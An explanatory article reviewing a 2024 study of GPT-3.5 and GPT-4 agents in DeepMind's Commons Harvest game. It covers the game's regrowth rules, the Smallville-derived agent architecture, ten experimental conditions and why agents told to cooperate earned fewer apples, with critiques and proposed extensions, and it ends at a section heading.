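# Mosquera et al. on whether language-model agents cooperate in Melting Pot

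## The study and the apple-harvesting game it used

Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play games when a program describes the state of play in words and the model picks a move. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, asked whether such players would cooperate to preserve a shared resource. They put agents driven by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into Commons Harvest, a computer game in which players gather apples from trees that die if stripped bare. Agents told to cooperate earned less than both agents told to be selfish and agents given neither instruction. The researchers attributed this mainly to the cooperative agents' reluctance to attack other players, even when that was the only way to stop someone from ruining a tree.

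All seven authors worked at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, and Google's Research Scholar Program supported the work. They posted a preprint in March 2024 and revised it that June. *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in volume 7, issue 2, in February 2026, by which time GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were well behind the best models. Four of the seven also compared language-model agents with human players in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025).

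### Social dilemmas and cooperative AI

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The usual example is fishing, where each crew gains by catching more fish, but the damage to the stock affects every crew, and if they all catch more, the fish run out.

Fish stocks belong to a class that economists call common-pool resources. *Managing a Commons*, a university teaching chapter, gives the two defining features: one person's use leaves less for others, and keeping people out is hard. The chapter also quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin's line of 1968, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." The ruin goes by the name of the tragedy of the commons. Standard game theory predicts it for self-interested players, yet, as Perolat, Leibo and colleagues pointed out in 2017, human societies sometimes avoid it. (Their paper also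 turned the apple game into a test for learning programs, and DeepMind's later version descends from it.)

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents can get along with one another and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a world in which AI agents from different companies buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate on behalf of users who want different things. Even if each agent acts sensibly for its own user, the result may be free-riding, exploitation or open conflict. Whoever runs the platform may have little control over the agents' goals.

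### How Melting Pot tests agents

Commons Harvest is part of Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-player games for testing how artificial agents behave towards one another. DeepMind built the suite for agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning by trial and error with a numerical reward. Agents that train together get used to each other's habits, and a team that cooperates in training may stop when an unfamiliar agent joins. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) set out to test for this. They gave the example of a self-driving car maker that can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and needs them to behave well in either case.

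Each Melting Pot scenario combines a substrate, which is the game world and its rules, with a background population of co-players that the agents under test have never met. The agents under test, called the focal population, may practise in the substrate as much as their designers like, but only with each other. When focal players are the majority, the scenario tests whether their conventions survive a few outsiders, and when they are the minority, it tests whether they can adapt to the conventions of others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded edition with more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios.

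The score is the average reward of the focal players. With m focal players who earn R₁ to Rₘ, it is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

and the strangers' rewards do not enter into it. Nor does the way the focal players share the total among themselves: one agent with thirty apples and two with none score the same as three agents with ten each. Leibo and colleagues knew that the number leaves things out, and suggested secondary measures such as the effect on the background population and the inequality of rewards. They kept the simple average as the main measure because it is easy to interpret and works for every game in the suite.

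An early Melting Pot result makes the Bogotá finding seem less odd, because it showed that building in concern for the group did not reliably make the group do well. Reinforcement learners trained on the whole group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar co-players than learners trained on their own reward.

Mosquera and colleagues used only one substrate, Commons Harvest, which leaves out much of what Melting Pot covers. In Clean Up, players must leave an orchard to clean a polluted river, so cooperation means doing unpleasant work for everyone's benefit. In Coins, a player's partner may punish greed and reward restraint. A population of agents could do badly at sharing apples and well at either of these, or the reverse.

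They also changed the protocol in ways that affect what the scores mean. Melting Pot players normally get unlimited practice and have to discover the rules by playing, whereas the language-model agents had no practice in the game and got a written description of its rules. In most of the tests, three agents, usually with identical instructions, played only with one another and met no unfamiliar players. This is closer to what Leibo and colleagues call universalization, a test in which copies of one player fill every seat to show what happens if everyone behaves that way. Only one setup included bots, which were trained by reinforcement learning to harvest without restraint and attack others. So these experiments could not have supported a claim as broad as "cooperates in Melting Pot", whatever their results.

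### The rules of Commons Harvest

Players move on a grid of 18 rows and 24 columns, which has six trees in the standard version of the study's game. Each tree is a connected patch of tiles, and each tile has either an apple or just grass. Players score only by collecting apples, getting one point for each apple tile they walk onto. They see only the part of the map around them, so an agent may harvest a tree's apples without knowing how many remain on its far side.

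A taken apple may grow back. At each step, every bare tile has some chance of producing a new apple, depending on how many apples are within two tiles of it. Distance is measured in a straight line, so twelve tiles are in range: the eight that touch the bare tile and the four that are two steps away along a row or column. In the study's version, grass with no apple in range disappears, but it returns if an apple later grows close enough. A tree that has lost all its apples cannot produce more.

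Agapiou and colleagues give the probability that a tile produces an apple at each step. If that probability is p, the average wait is 1/p steps, as long as the number of apples nearby stays the same.

| Apples within two tiles | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Forever |

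The value in the third row may not be the one the study used. The game has several variants, and the study took its bots from "open", where no walls protect the trees. *Commons Harvest*, the documentation of an independent port of the game, lists a default regrowth probability of 0.0025 for that variant with one apple nearby, which cuts the wait from 1,000 steps to 400. Mosquera and colleagues do not report the values they used, but the basic problem is the same with either number.

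As a simple example, a tree might have thirteen tiles, with one in the center and the other twelve within two tiles of it. If the only apple left is in the center, all twelve bare tiles are in range of it, and each has a 0.001 chance of producing an apple per step. The chance that at least one does so in a given step is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%, so the average wait for the next apple is about 84 steps. With the port's higher value, it is 34. If the last apple is instead at one of the tree's four tips, only four bare tiles are in range, and the average wait at 0.001 is about 250 steps.

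Suppose the same tree has three apples left, the central one and two of its neighbours at a right angle. Three of the ten bare tiles then have all three apples in range, four have two and three have one. Across these tiles, a new apple grows after about eleven steps on average, nearly eight times as fast as with only the central apple. Sparing the last apple, as advised, keeps the tree alive, but apples grow back much faster when more are left, so a group that wants many apples should stop picking well before the last one.

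A player who eats the last apple on a tree gains one point, but the tree never produces another apple. A player alone on the map therefore has no reason to eat it, except near the end of the game, when too little time remains for regrowth to make up for the forgone point. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the presence of other players creates a reason to eat it, because one of them may take it first.

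As an invented example, suppose a tree that survives would bring each of three players five more apples before the game ends, and let q be the chance that another player eats the last apple if this one leaves it. Eating the apple is worth 1, and leaving it is worth 5 × (1 − q) on average. A player who cares only about its own score should therefore leave the apple if q is below 80% and eat it if q is above. The better choice depends on what the player expects the others to do. Three players who are confident of each other's restraint will share fifteen apples, but if each is sure that somebody else will take the last one, each is right to take it first, and the group gets one apple instead of fifteen.

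### Attacks, and what good play requires

Players can also fire a short beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for five steps, after which the victim reappears at a random place in the starting area. An attack earns no points and takes time that the attacker could have spent picking apples, but if it saves a tree, everyone who eats from that tree benefits. Policing the commons is therefore itself a small social dilemma, because each player would prefer that somebody else did it.

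According to Mosquera and colleagues, good players leave the last apple on every tree and attack any bot or agent whose harvesting threatens to kill a tree. Against the bots that the study borrowed, Agapiou and colleagues similarly recommend that the focal players harvest sustainably and fire whenever a bot comes too close to a patch. They add that this takes some skill because the bots have experience in dodging.

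The second rule is harder to follow than it sounds. A hit removes an intruder for only five steps, while the thirteen-tile tree needs 84 steps, on average, to grow its next apple when only one is left. One hit will rarely be enough, so a defender has to hit the intruder repeatedly or rely on it reappearing at random near another tree, which may only move the problem there. The defender also has to pick the right target, because hitting a neighbour who was harvesting with restraint does nothing for the tree and reduces the group's picking time.

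A game with a known cooperative policy suits this kind of test because researchers can see where play goes wrong. They can't tell from a low score alone whether the agents were greedy, lost, or too slow to find the trees. In Commons Harvest, they can also count how often an agent walked towards the last apple on a tree, how often it attacked, and whom it attacked, then compare those counts with what the two rules require.

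Cooperating in Commons Harvest can also mean shooting another player, which people would normally call uncooperative. If a player is overharvesting a tree and the others can't talk to it, shooting that player protects the tree for the group. An agent that relies on the usual associations of the word "cooperative", without working out what the group needs in this game, won't shoot, and the tree will die.

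## How the game was put into words and the agents were built

### From a map to sentences

Melting Pot stores its games as stacked two-dimensional layers of objects, which Mosquera and colleagues had to turn into text. They first tried what seemed the most intuitive method, a matrix in which different symbols stand for different objects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble working out from the matrix where objects were relative to each other, though the paper gives no measurements of this. The researchers then replaced the matrix with a program, the observation generator, that describes every relevant object in a sentence with its row and column.

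The generator has twelve sentence templates. Four describe things in view: another agent, an apple, a patch of grass and a tree. The rest report events, such as an apple growing or grass disappearing, because the game goes on while an agent waits for its turn. When a player takes an apple, the sentence includes that player's name. When a player fires at another, bystanders read only that "someone" was attacked and where, and only the victim learns the attacker's name. Bystanders can therefore tell who is overharvesting, but have to guess from positions who is shooting.

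Each apple is labelled with the number of its tree, so the model doesn't have to work out which tree it belongs to. But the model still has to calculate distances from coordinates, for example to tell whether an apple at (9, 20) is close enough to help bare grass at (8, 21) regrow. A person could see this on a map. *NestRL* (2026), which put a language model into the cooking game Overcooked, gave it a map drawn in text characters with a legend, plus a list of the objects within reach. Models improved a great deal in the years between the two papers, so this difference doesn't show that the Bogotá team chose badly.

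Every prompt also contained a fixed description of the world, the only general information about the game that the agents received. It covers apples, grass, trees, walls and the size of the grid. It gives the chance of regrowth only as something that "depends on" the number of apples within two tiles, without numbers or any statement that more apples make regrowth likelier. It adds that grass disappears when no apple is in range, so an agent has to work out that a stripped tree never recovers. The description includes no advice on restraint, no mention of bots and no explanation of what an attack does.

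Some of these gaps suit the study's purpose. The researchers wanted to see how the models would interpret cooperation in an unfamiliar setting, and an agent told to "leave the last apple" would only have shown that it could follow instructions. But omitting the direction of the regrowth rule makes the game partly a test of guessing how apples grow, and an agent that guesses wrong will look greedy.

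### Actions and turns

The paper lists four high-level actions. An agent can go to a position, explore towards a position, stay put, or immobilize a named player at a position. Ordinary code then handles the walking, turning and aiming.

This saves the model from picking every step, but it makes the agents' control coarser. An agent that has set off for a distant tile can't change course until its next turn. The paper also doesn't say whether the route-finding code steers around apples. If it doesn't, an agent that crosses a tree eats every apple in its path, possibly including one it meant to spare.

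None of the four actions lets an agent send a message, so the agents can't agree to leave a tree alone, warn each other about a bot or explain why they fired. They can judge the others only by what they see them do.

In each round, every agent picks one action, and the round lasts until all the agents have finished theirs. The bots keep moving throughout the round, making one move for every two the agents make, so they get extra time at the trees when one agent takes a long walk. (The bots move at half the agents' speed if the count is per agent, or at the same speed if it covers both agents in the bot setup together.) A simulation ends after a set number of rounds, typically 100, or as soon as no apples remain.

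### An architecture from a simulated town

A language model keeps no information from one call to the next unless a program puts that information back into the prompt. That program and the prompts it fills in make up the agent's architecture. Mosquera and colleagues adapted theirs from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to run 25 characters in Smallville, a small town in the style of the game *The Sims*.

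Park and colleagues wanted believable behaviour. Their characters wake up, go to work, remember whom they have met and gossip about a local election. In one run, the researchers gave a café owner the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. The owner invited others, another character helped decorate, and five characters came. That coordination depended on conversation, which the apple-gathering agents did not have.

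The main alternative was *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent for the building game Minecraft. Voyager writes code for its own actions, tests it and saves what works in a library of skills. Mosquera and colleagues considered Voyager viable but too inflexible, and they preferred the simplicity of defining actions outside the architecture. They also considered the Smallville design one of the most versatile available.

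Choosing the Smallville design was reasonable, because a library of skills would have been of little use with only four fixed actions. But Voyager also checks whether each program achieved its aim and revises the ones that failed. The Smallville design has no comparable check, because a character can be believable while making poor decisions.

### Three memories and a retrieval score

Each agent has a long-term memory, a short-term memory and a spatial memory. The long-term memory is a database of past observations and of the thoughts that the modules produce. OpenAI's Ada model turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the program can find entries related to a given question. The short-term memory is a simple lookup table for things the agent always needs, such as its name and its current observations. The spatial memory holds the agent's position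 and the direction it faces, and includes functions for finding a route.

Long-term memory soon holds more than a prompt should, so the program has to select. Park and colleagues gave each memory a score and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to that of the question. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it stores the memory. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone on a date got an 8. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Park and colleagues rescaled all three to run from 0 to 1 and set every weight α to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

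Mosquera and colleagues kept the three ingredients but gave every memory an importance of 10, whether it was of a patch of grass or of a bot eating a tree's last apple. Importance therefore adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect how the memories rank.

The paper prints the recency formula as eʰ, where h is the number of hours that have passed, so the score rises from 2.7 after one hour to about 22,000 after ten. As printed, it would make the agents favor their oldest memories. It is best read as a misprint, probably a missing minus sign. Even e⁻ʰ would fade far faster than the original Smallville score, halving in about 42 minutes of game time rather than 138 hours. The clock in the paper's sample memory appears to advance by about an hour per game step, so recency would then separate only the newest few memories from the rest, and the agents would rank older ones by relevance.

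A fault here would do limited damage because only the reflection module uses the score. The prompts for planning and acting don't include memories retrieved this way, so a bad selection could affect an agent's moves only through the insights the module draws from it.

### From perception to action

At the start of each turn, the perception module sorts the observation generator's sentences by distance and passes on the ten nearest. It then writes a longer memory that combines the current view with what has changed since the last turn. Because the list is limited to ten, a thirteen-tile tree in full view would fill it, and a bot approaching from the tree's far side might be left out.

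**Deciding whether to react.** The model next reads the new observations alongside the agent's current plan and queued actions, and answers true or false to whether the agent should change course. If the answer is false and actions remain in the queue, the agent continues with them.

In the planning step, if the answer is true, the model writes a new plan and a set of goals. The prompt asks how the agent should behave in the long term "to maximize its wellbeing". The action prompt also emphasizes the agent's own welfare, with questions about what would bring "the best benefit for you" and what might harm that welfare.

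All the agents received these instructions, including those with a personality that told them to cooperate. The agents without a personality therefore had a self-interested goal and were not a neutral baseline, while the cooperative agents had two goals that could conflict. The words "long term" soften the self-interested goal somewhat, since an agent that thinks ahead has selfish reasons to keep a tree alive, but they give it no reason to care how many apples the others get.

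**Reflection.** After every 30 observations, or roughly every three rounds, the model writes the three most important questions that those observations raise. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws three insights from them, which go into long-term memory. Characters in Smallville instead reflected once the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, so they reflected sooner when more was happening.

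**Action.** The last prompt contains the plan, the goals, the personality, the ten nearest observations, the recent changes, the positions of known trees and the ten latest reflections. At three insights per reflection, the ten latest cover only about the last ten rounds. A lesson from early in the game is therefore missing from the prompt unless it is in the plan or the agent has drawn it again. The model must write down opportunities, threats, options, the consequences of each option and a final analysis before it names an action.

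GPT-4 handled this last step, and GPT-3.5 ran most of the other modules. GPT-4 therefore chose every move, but it relied on plans and insights that GPT-3.5, the weaker model, had written. If GPT-3.5 misjudged how trees regrow, the agent's plan would contain that mistake, and the description of the world given to GPT-4 was too vague to correct it.

The opening line of the printed action prompt has a blank for the agent's name, but the instructions after it are to give the next action "for Laura" and to answer in Laura's voice. If the prompt were used exactly as printed, an agent named Pedro would read about Pedro's situation and then choose Laura's move. More likely, the researchers printed a copy with one agent's name already filled in.

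*Aprendizaje por refuerzo multiagente en entornos sociales* (Pinzón Roncancio, 2023), an undergraduate thesis by one of the study's authors, tested language-model planners with the Smallville architecture in the same apple game. The planners' behaviour was highly sensitive to how the prompts were built and what they said about the agents. Conventional reinforcement learners were better at holding back for later reward, but had trouble identifying and confronting threats.

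### One turn at tree 6

Mosquera and colleagues print a sample of the memories that the perception module writes. It stops before the agent's decision but contains enough to follow a turn through the modules. Positions are given as row and column, so a smaller first number means further north.

| Game clock | What the memory records |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | bot_1 takes the apple at (8, 20) |
| 06:00 | bot_1 takes the apple at (8, 21), and an apple grows at (9, 20) |
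| 07:00 | Laura takes an apple at (2, 15) |
| 09:00 | The agent is at (10, 20), facing north, with a reward of 1. It sees an apple at (9, 20) and grass at (8, 20), both part of tree 6 |

The memory also records the agent's previous action as "grab apple (9, 20)". Grabbing is not one of the four actions the paper lists, so the sample may come from a different version of the program.

The agent perceives only two objects, the apple one tile away and the grass two tiles away, so the limit of ten has no effect. (The bot's second apple should have left grass at (8, 21) as well, so the printed sample is probably abridged.) The program stores the text in long-term memory with the usual importance of 10.

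GPT-3.5 then decides whether the agent should react. Suppose the agent had planned to keep eating from tree 6. If a bot has taken two of the tree's apples within two hours, the agent has good reason to reconsider, so GPT-3.5 should answer "true". The new plan could be to defend the tree, but it could just as well be to eat the remaining apples before the bot returns, which is also a sensible way for the agent to look after its own wellbeing.

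If these observations bring the count to 30, the agent reflects. One of its three questions might be whether bot_1 endangers the trees, and the program would look up earlier sightings of the bot. No other step lets the agent use stored observations to infer how the bot behaves. Without a reflection, it can judge the bot only by the two thefts and any earlier insights it still holds.

GPT-4 now chooses the next action. It probably can't attack the bot, because the prompt requires a position from the current observations and the bot doesn't appear in them. The agent has information about which apples the bot took, but not about where it went afterwards. The agent can still eat the apple at (9, 20), leave it or explore.

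Which of these is best depends on whether that apple is the last one on tree 6. The agent can't tell, because it sees only one apple and the tree may extend beyond its view. The generator's sentence for trees counts only the visible apples and grass, and includes a warning that there may be more elsewhere. The new apple at (9, 20) is weak evidence that others are nearby, since regrowth is 25 times as likely with three apples in range as with one, but the agents never received those numbers. If the agent saw apples on the far side of the tree a few rounds ago, the sighting is in long-term memory, and GPT-4 will receive it only if an earlier plan or reflection mentioned it. The agent could walk around the tree to look, but that would use up its turn while the bot kept moving.

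## How cooperation was tested and what the agents did

### Ten conditions

Mosquera and colleagues simulated ten whole games in each of ten conditions. Five conditions used the map with six trees and varied the agents' personality through a sentence or short description in the prompt, which told all three to be cooperative or selfish. Three put the agents around a single tree in a confined space. One added bots, and in the last, every agent learned at the start that one of them, Pedro, was selfish.

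| Personality | Trees | Players | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 agents | $8.57 |
| Cooperative | 6 | 3 agents | $7.00 |
| Cooperative, with a definition | 6 | 3 agents | $15.63 |
| Selfish | 6 | 3 agents | $8.60 |
| Selfish, with a definition | 6 | 3 agents | $9.73 |
| None | 1 | 3 agents | $0.78 |
| Cooperative | 1 | 3 agents | $0.78 |
| Selfish | 1 | 3 agents | $0.83 |
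| Not specified | Unclear | 2 agents, 2 bots | $1.88 |
| Pedro selfish, the others none | 6 | 3 agents | $10.05 |

The averages add up to $63.85, so the hundred runs cost about $640. The runs took about 175 hours, based on the running times in the revised preprint.

The definitions were short descriptions of how a cooperative or selfish player would behave in this game. Adding one to the selfish instruction raised the cost by 13%, but adding one to the cooperative instruction more than doubled it. In a footnote to the first version of the preprint, the researchers said they had run this condition through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure may have charged more or supplied a different version of the models. If the version was different, the definition isn't the only difference between this condition and the other four with six trees.

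### What the researchers counted

The main measure was per capita reward, the average number of apples each agent ate. This average doesn't show how a group got its apples or lost its trees, so the researchers also counted how often agents chose to attack and how often the beam hit another agent.

They built a third measure for the moment when a tree is down to its last apple:

last-apple indicator = (times the agent moved closer to a tree's last apple) / (times a tree's last apple was the nearest apple to the agent)

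If the nearest apple was the last on its tree twenty times and the agent moved closer to it in twelve of those cases, the indicator is 0.6. An agent that deliberately spares last apples should score low.

The researchers noted that the indicator can count a step towards an apple the agent couldn't see, because the nearest apple may lie outside its view. Even an agent that sees the apple may not know that it is the last one.

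A low score is also hard to define without a baseline. From a tile in line with the apple, one of the four steps leads closer, and from any other tile two do. If the researchers counted single steps, an agent wandering at random would score between 0.25 and 0.5. The indicator also doesn't measure restraint before only one apple is left, when restraint helps regrowth most.

### Personality and reward with six trees

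The groups without a personality earned the most, the selfish groups came next, and the cooperative groups earned the least. The preprint shows the rewards in a chart and includes no significance tests, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The order of the five averages is at best suggestive evidence that personality made a difference. If it made none, the order would be random, and the two cooperative conditions would still take the bottom two places one time in ten. The spread of the individual runs could make the case stronger or weaker. With just ten runs per condition, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if that difference was at least about 1.3 times the typical spread between runs.

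Agents without a personality and selfish agents without a definition attacked the most, and both kinds of cooperative agents attacked the least. Selfish agents with a definition attacked less than those without one and spent more of their turns exploring, and the researchers had no explanation for this difference.

The last-apple indicator, by contrast, was about the same in all five conditions. Cooperative agents were no more careful around a dying tree than selfish ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents had a limited understanding of the consequences of their actions.

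That reading is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the models partly disregard the instruction to be selfish and tend to harvest sustainably anyway. They based this suggestion on the fact that agents told to be selfish behaved much like agents without a personality. But if the agents didn't understand what kills a tree, it is odd to credit them with a tendency to keep trees alive. A simpler explanation is that the prompts already told every agent to look after its own wellbeing, so an instruction to be selfish added little.

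The prompt sensitivity that Pinzón Roncancio found makes the personality result fragile. The study tested only two wordings of "cooperative", one of them through a different service, and a third wording might have produced a different order.

### One tree for three agents

When there was only one tree, all three agents could always see it, so none could fail because it couldn't find food. The cooperative agents gathered apples more slowly than the others, and their tree kept its apples slightly longer, but they had no clear advantage in reward. The researchers concluded that none of the groups had harvested sustainably, and blamed the agents' poor understanding of the world and their lack of any means to communicate or coordinate.

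The running costs suggest how quickly the trees died. One-tree games cost about a tenth as much as six-tree games and took roughly a tenth of the time. A game ends early only when no apples remain, so if the six-tree games ran for most of their hundred rounds, the single tree typically lasted around ten. (The cooperative games cost the same on average as those without a personality, so the costs give no sign that cooperation bought extra rounds.)

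Sustainable harvesting requires a lot of waiting, so picking a little more slowly isn't enough. Take the thirteen-tile tree from the earlier example and the regrowth chances that Agapiou and colleagues give. Suppose the group always leaves seven apples, placed so that each of the six bare tiles has at least three apples in range. The tree then grows a new apple about every seven steps. Over 300 steps the group gets about 42 apples, plus the six it took at the start, whereas a group that strips the tree gets thirteen, plus whatever grows back while it is picking. But when three agents share the sustainable harvest, each eats only about once every 21 steps. For the other twenty, it has to leave visible apples alone and trust the others to do the same.

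### Why the cooperative agents earned less

Mosquera and colleagues blamed the low rewards mainly on the reluctance to attack, and suggested that language models equate cooperation with not attacking.

The reluctance to attack is well supported, since the two cooperative conditions had the fewest attacks. The reason for it is less certain, because the results include attack counts but no examples of the reasoning the model wrote before each action. Such examples could have shown whether agents considered firing and rejected it as uncooperative, or never considered it.

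It is also unclear why attacking would have earned these groups more apples. All three agents were told to cooperate, and none was assigned to defect. They still had reason to stop one another, because cooperative agents approached last apples about as often as other agents did. But the attacks in the better-earning groups may have helped just by taking a harvester out of the game for five steps, whether or not it was overharvesting. This is an inference, though the researchers mention thinning the crowd around a tree as one use of an attack.

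An older experiment supports this. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained self-interested learners in an earlier version of the apple game, where players could hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. At first the learners moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. As they became efficient pickers, they depleted the apples until they were collecting less than half as many as at the start. Then they learned to shoot each other, at first only when apples were scarce and later also when they were plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer players were picking at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learners harvested much less sustainably.

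The effect should be weaker in the Bogotá game, where a hit keeps an agent out of play for 5 steps rather than 25. In a hypothetical 500-step game with three agents, twenty hits would lose them 100 of their 1,500 combined steps, or about 7%. With 25-step removals, they would lose a third. A well-timed hit can still save a tree, but random shooting would have to be frequent to reduce harvesting much.

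Slow picking may instead explain why the cooperative agents finished behind in the six-tree games. They gathered apples at a lower rate in the one-tree games, and doing the same with six trees could have put them behind even without any shots being fired. Slower picking helps only if it keeps trees alive, and the last-apple indicator gives no evidence that these agents spared trees that were down to their last apple. However, cooperative games with six trees cost about 18% less to run than those in which agents had no assigned personality. They may have ended sooner because the trees were dead, which would fit the researchers' account better, or the agents may have changed their plans less often.

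Repeating the six-tree games with the beam disabled would help separate these explanations. If the cooperative groups still earned the least, their reluctance to attack couldn't be the main cause. The existing fifty runs could also provide some evidence by showing whether groups with the same personality earned more in games where they attacked more.

### Agents against bots

The bots came from a Melting Pot scenario in which two of them join five focal players. DeepMind trained them alongside other bots that received a bonus for firing, and they became quick to shoot anyone nearby. In the Bogotá version, two agents faced the same two bots, so fewer defenders shared the work of guarding trees.

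The number of trees in this condition is uncertain. The preprint describes it as having "the same base configuration" directly after the one-tree games, which could mean one tree or the standard six. The researchers also write that agents found trees more easily than bots did, which makes little sense with one tree. The cost suggests six trees too. A run cost $0.94 per agent, against about $0.26 with one tree and $2.86 with six and no personality, which would fit a larger map that the bots stripped early.

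The bots consistently earned more than the agents. They took whatever apples they could see, while the agents spent more time exploring or moving around. But the bots' rewards stopped growing sooner, and in half of the runs at least one agent outscored a bot. In those runs, the agents found trees more easily and tended to attack others who were eating from the same tree. The researchers concluded that agents can sometimes outperform the bots' greedy strategy.

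If the agents and bots were equally good, at least one agent would outscore at least one bot in five games out of six, because this fails to happen only when both bots finish above both agents. It happened in only half the games, which is better evidence of the agents' weakness than of their strength.

Bots attacked almost five times as often as agents, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as effective. If "effective" means the share of shots that hit, the bots still landed up to two and a half times as many hits. Some of the agents' accuracy probably came from the code that aimed their shots. The researchers reviewed the runs by hand and noticed that bots fired more when they could see no apples, sometimes at nobody. They judged the agents' behaviour more coherent and closer to that of humans. The comparison with humans was an impression, because the study had no human players, unlike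 the later one by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues.

The preprint contradicts itself on whether agents or bots killed more trees. According to the main text, agents took last apples more often than bots did, but according to the chart's caption, bots took them more often. The caption is probably right, because the text later praises the agents for sometimes showing restraint.

The two agents also never played on this map without bots, so the study can't show how much damage the bots did. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, make such a comparison by measuring a group's welfare over time with and without a disruption, such as the arrival of players who overharvest. They divide the area under the disrupted curve by the area under the undisturbed one. A value near 1 means the disruption made little difference.

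The bots' higher score also doesn't show that reinforcement learning suits this game better than a language model does. These bots overharvested and fired constantly, while the conventional learners in Pinzón Roncancio's thesis showed restraint but handled threats poorly. Much of the difference seems to come from training. According to Agapiou and colleagues, self-interested agents trained with the bots' algorithm generally overharvest in this game, but the learners of Perolat and colleagues eventually sustained the apple supply by shooting each other.

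### The agents and Pedro

In the last condition, all three agents learned at the start that Pedro would act entirely selfishly and that this put the trees at risk. Pedro's own prompt included the instruction to be selfish and its definition, and the other two agents had no personality. Those two aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. Each had two possible targets, so an agent with no preference would have aimed about 50% at Pedro. (The chart's caption refers to effective attacks, so the figure may cover only shots that hit.)

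This is good evidence that the agents could act on a warning. They connected a statement about one player's character with an action that the rules never described as a remedy, and they kept doing so throughout the game. But they didn't have to detect a defector, because the prompt had named one. The researchers acknowledged this, calling the information "forcibly implanted" and writing that agents need to acquire it themselves, by observation or from one another.

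Testing whether agents can detect selfishness would require a game in which Pedro is selfish and the others aren't told, so they have to infer it from the apples they see Pedro take. It would be equally informative to tell the agents that Pedro is selfish when Pedro actually harvests with restraint. If they still aimed most of their attacks at Pedro, they would be following the prompt without checking it against what they saw.

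The researchers also wrote that the attacks on Pedro helped sustain the environment. The results for this condition show only who attacked whom, not how many apples were gathered or trees lost, so the benefit is an assumption. The attacks could have saved trees, or they could have left more apples for two other agents who then stripped the trees themselves.

No condition combined the warning with cooperative agents, although this would have tested the idea that language models equate cooperation with not attacking. If cooperative agents had spared Pedro despite the warning, that would have strongly supported the idea. If they had attacked Pedro as readily as the agents without a personality did, it would seem more likely that they held back in the six-tree games because they had no obvious target.

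## What the authors proposed and what later experiments found

### Four capabilities and four modules

Mosquera and colleagues had to write the warning about Pedro into the prompt because nothing in the architecture reliably identified selfish players, and the agents couldn't warn each other. The researchers proposed a larger architecture to fill such gaps, starting from four capabilities set out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda by Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, including the first author of the original Melting Pot paper.

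Understanding means foreseeing the consequences of one's actions and grasping what others believe and want. Communication includes gathering information, coordinating, and judging whether a speaker is trying to deceive. Commitment is the ability to make promises and threats that others believe. Institutions are shared rules that apply to everyone and may also assign roles, power or resources. In the apple game, two agents with all four could see that a tree is in danger, agree to leave it alone, trust each other to do so, and know what happens to whoever breaks the agreement.

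The proposed understanding module would give the language model the agent's past observations and the current state of the game, and prompt it for rules that explain that state. Each rule would start as a hypothesis and be accepted once the agent had used it often enough to interpret the game. The model would also predict future states. An agent that had seen several stripped trees stay bare could learn that stripped trees don't regrow apples, which the world description does not state outright.

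A communication module would let agents ask each other useful questions and negotiate agreements. It would store the agreements separately so that others could hold the agents to them. A constitution module would give every agent the same starting rules, with penalties and rewards for particular behaviour. A reputation system would periodically use a language model to score each agent, based on the agreements and what the agent had done, and make the scores visible to everyone.

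There is no separate module for commitment, but the constitution's penalties and the reputation scores are meant to make promises credible. The preprint doesn't specify who would apply the penalties, and the only penalty available in the game is the beam, which the cooperative agents seldom used. A reputation for keeping agreements also wouldn't help agents judge a bot that can't make agreements.

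The researchers only proposed these modules in the 2024 preprint, and left building and evaluating them to future work. Later experiments, mostly in other games, are relevant to the ideas behind the modules.

### Guessing what other players will do

Within months, *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also extended the Smallville architecture, with a component similar to the understanding module. Its agent writes several guesses about another player's strategy and uses each to predict what that player will do next. A correct prediction moves the guess's value 30% of the way towards 1, and a wrong one moves it 30% of the way towards −1. The agent relies on a guess once its value passes 0.7, so a guess that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row.

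This agent did better than other language-model agents in most of 30 test scenarios, and better than reinforcement learners in three of four Melting Pot settings. None of the four was Commons Harvest, so the agent's rewards can't be compared with apples per agent. The method might help an agent recognize Pedro without a warning, but it wouldn't help the agent learn how apples regrow, because its guesses are about other players.

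### Communication, and a comparison with humans

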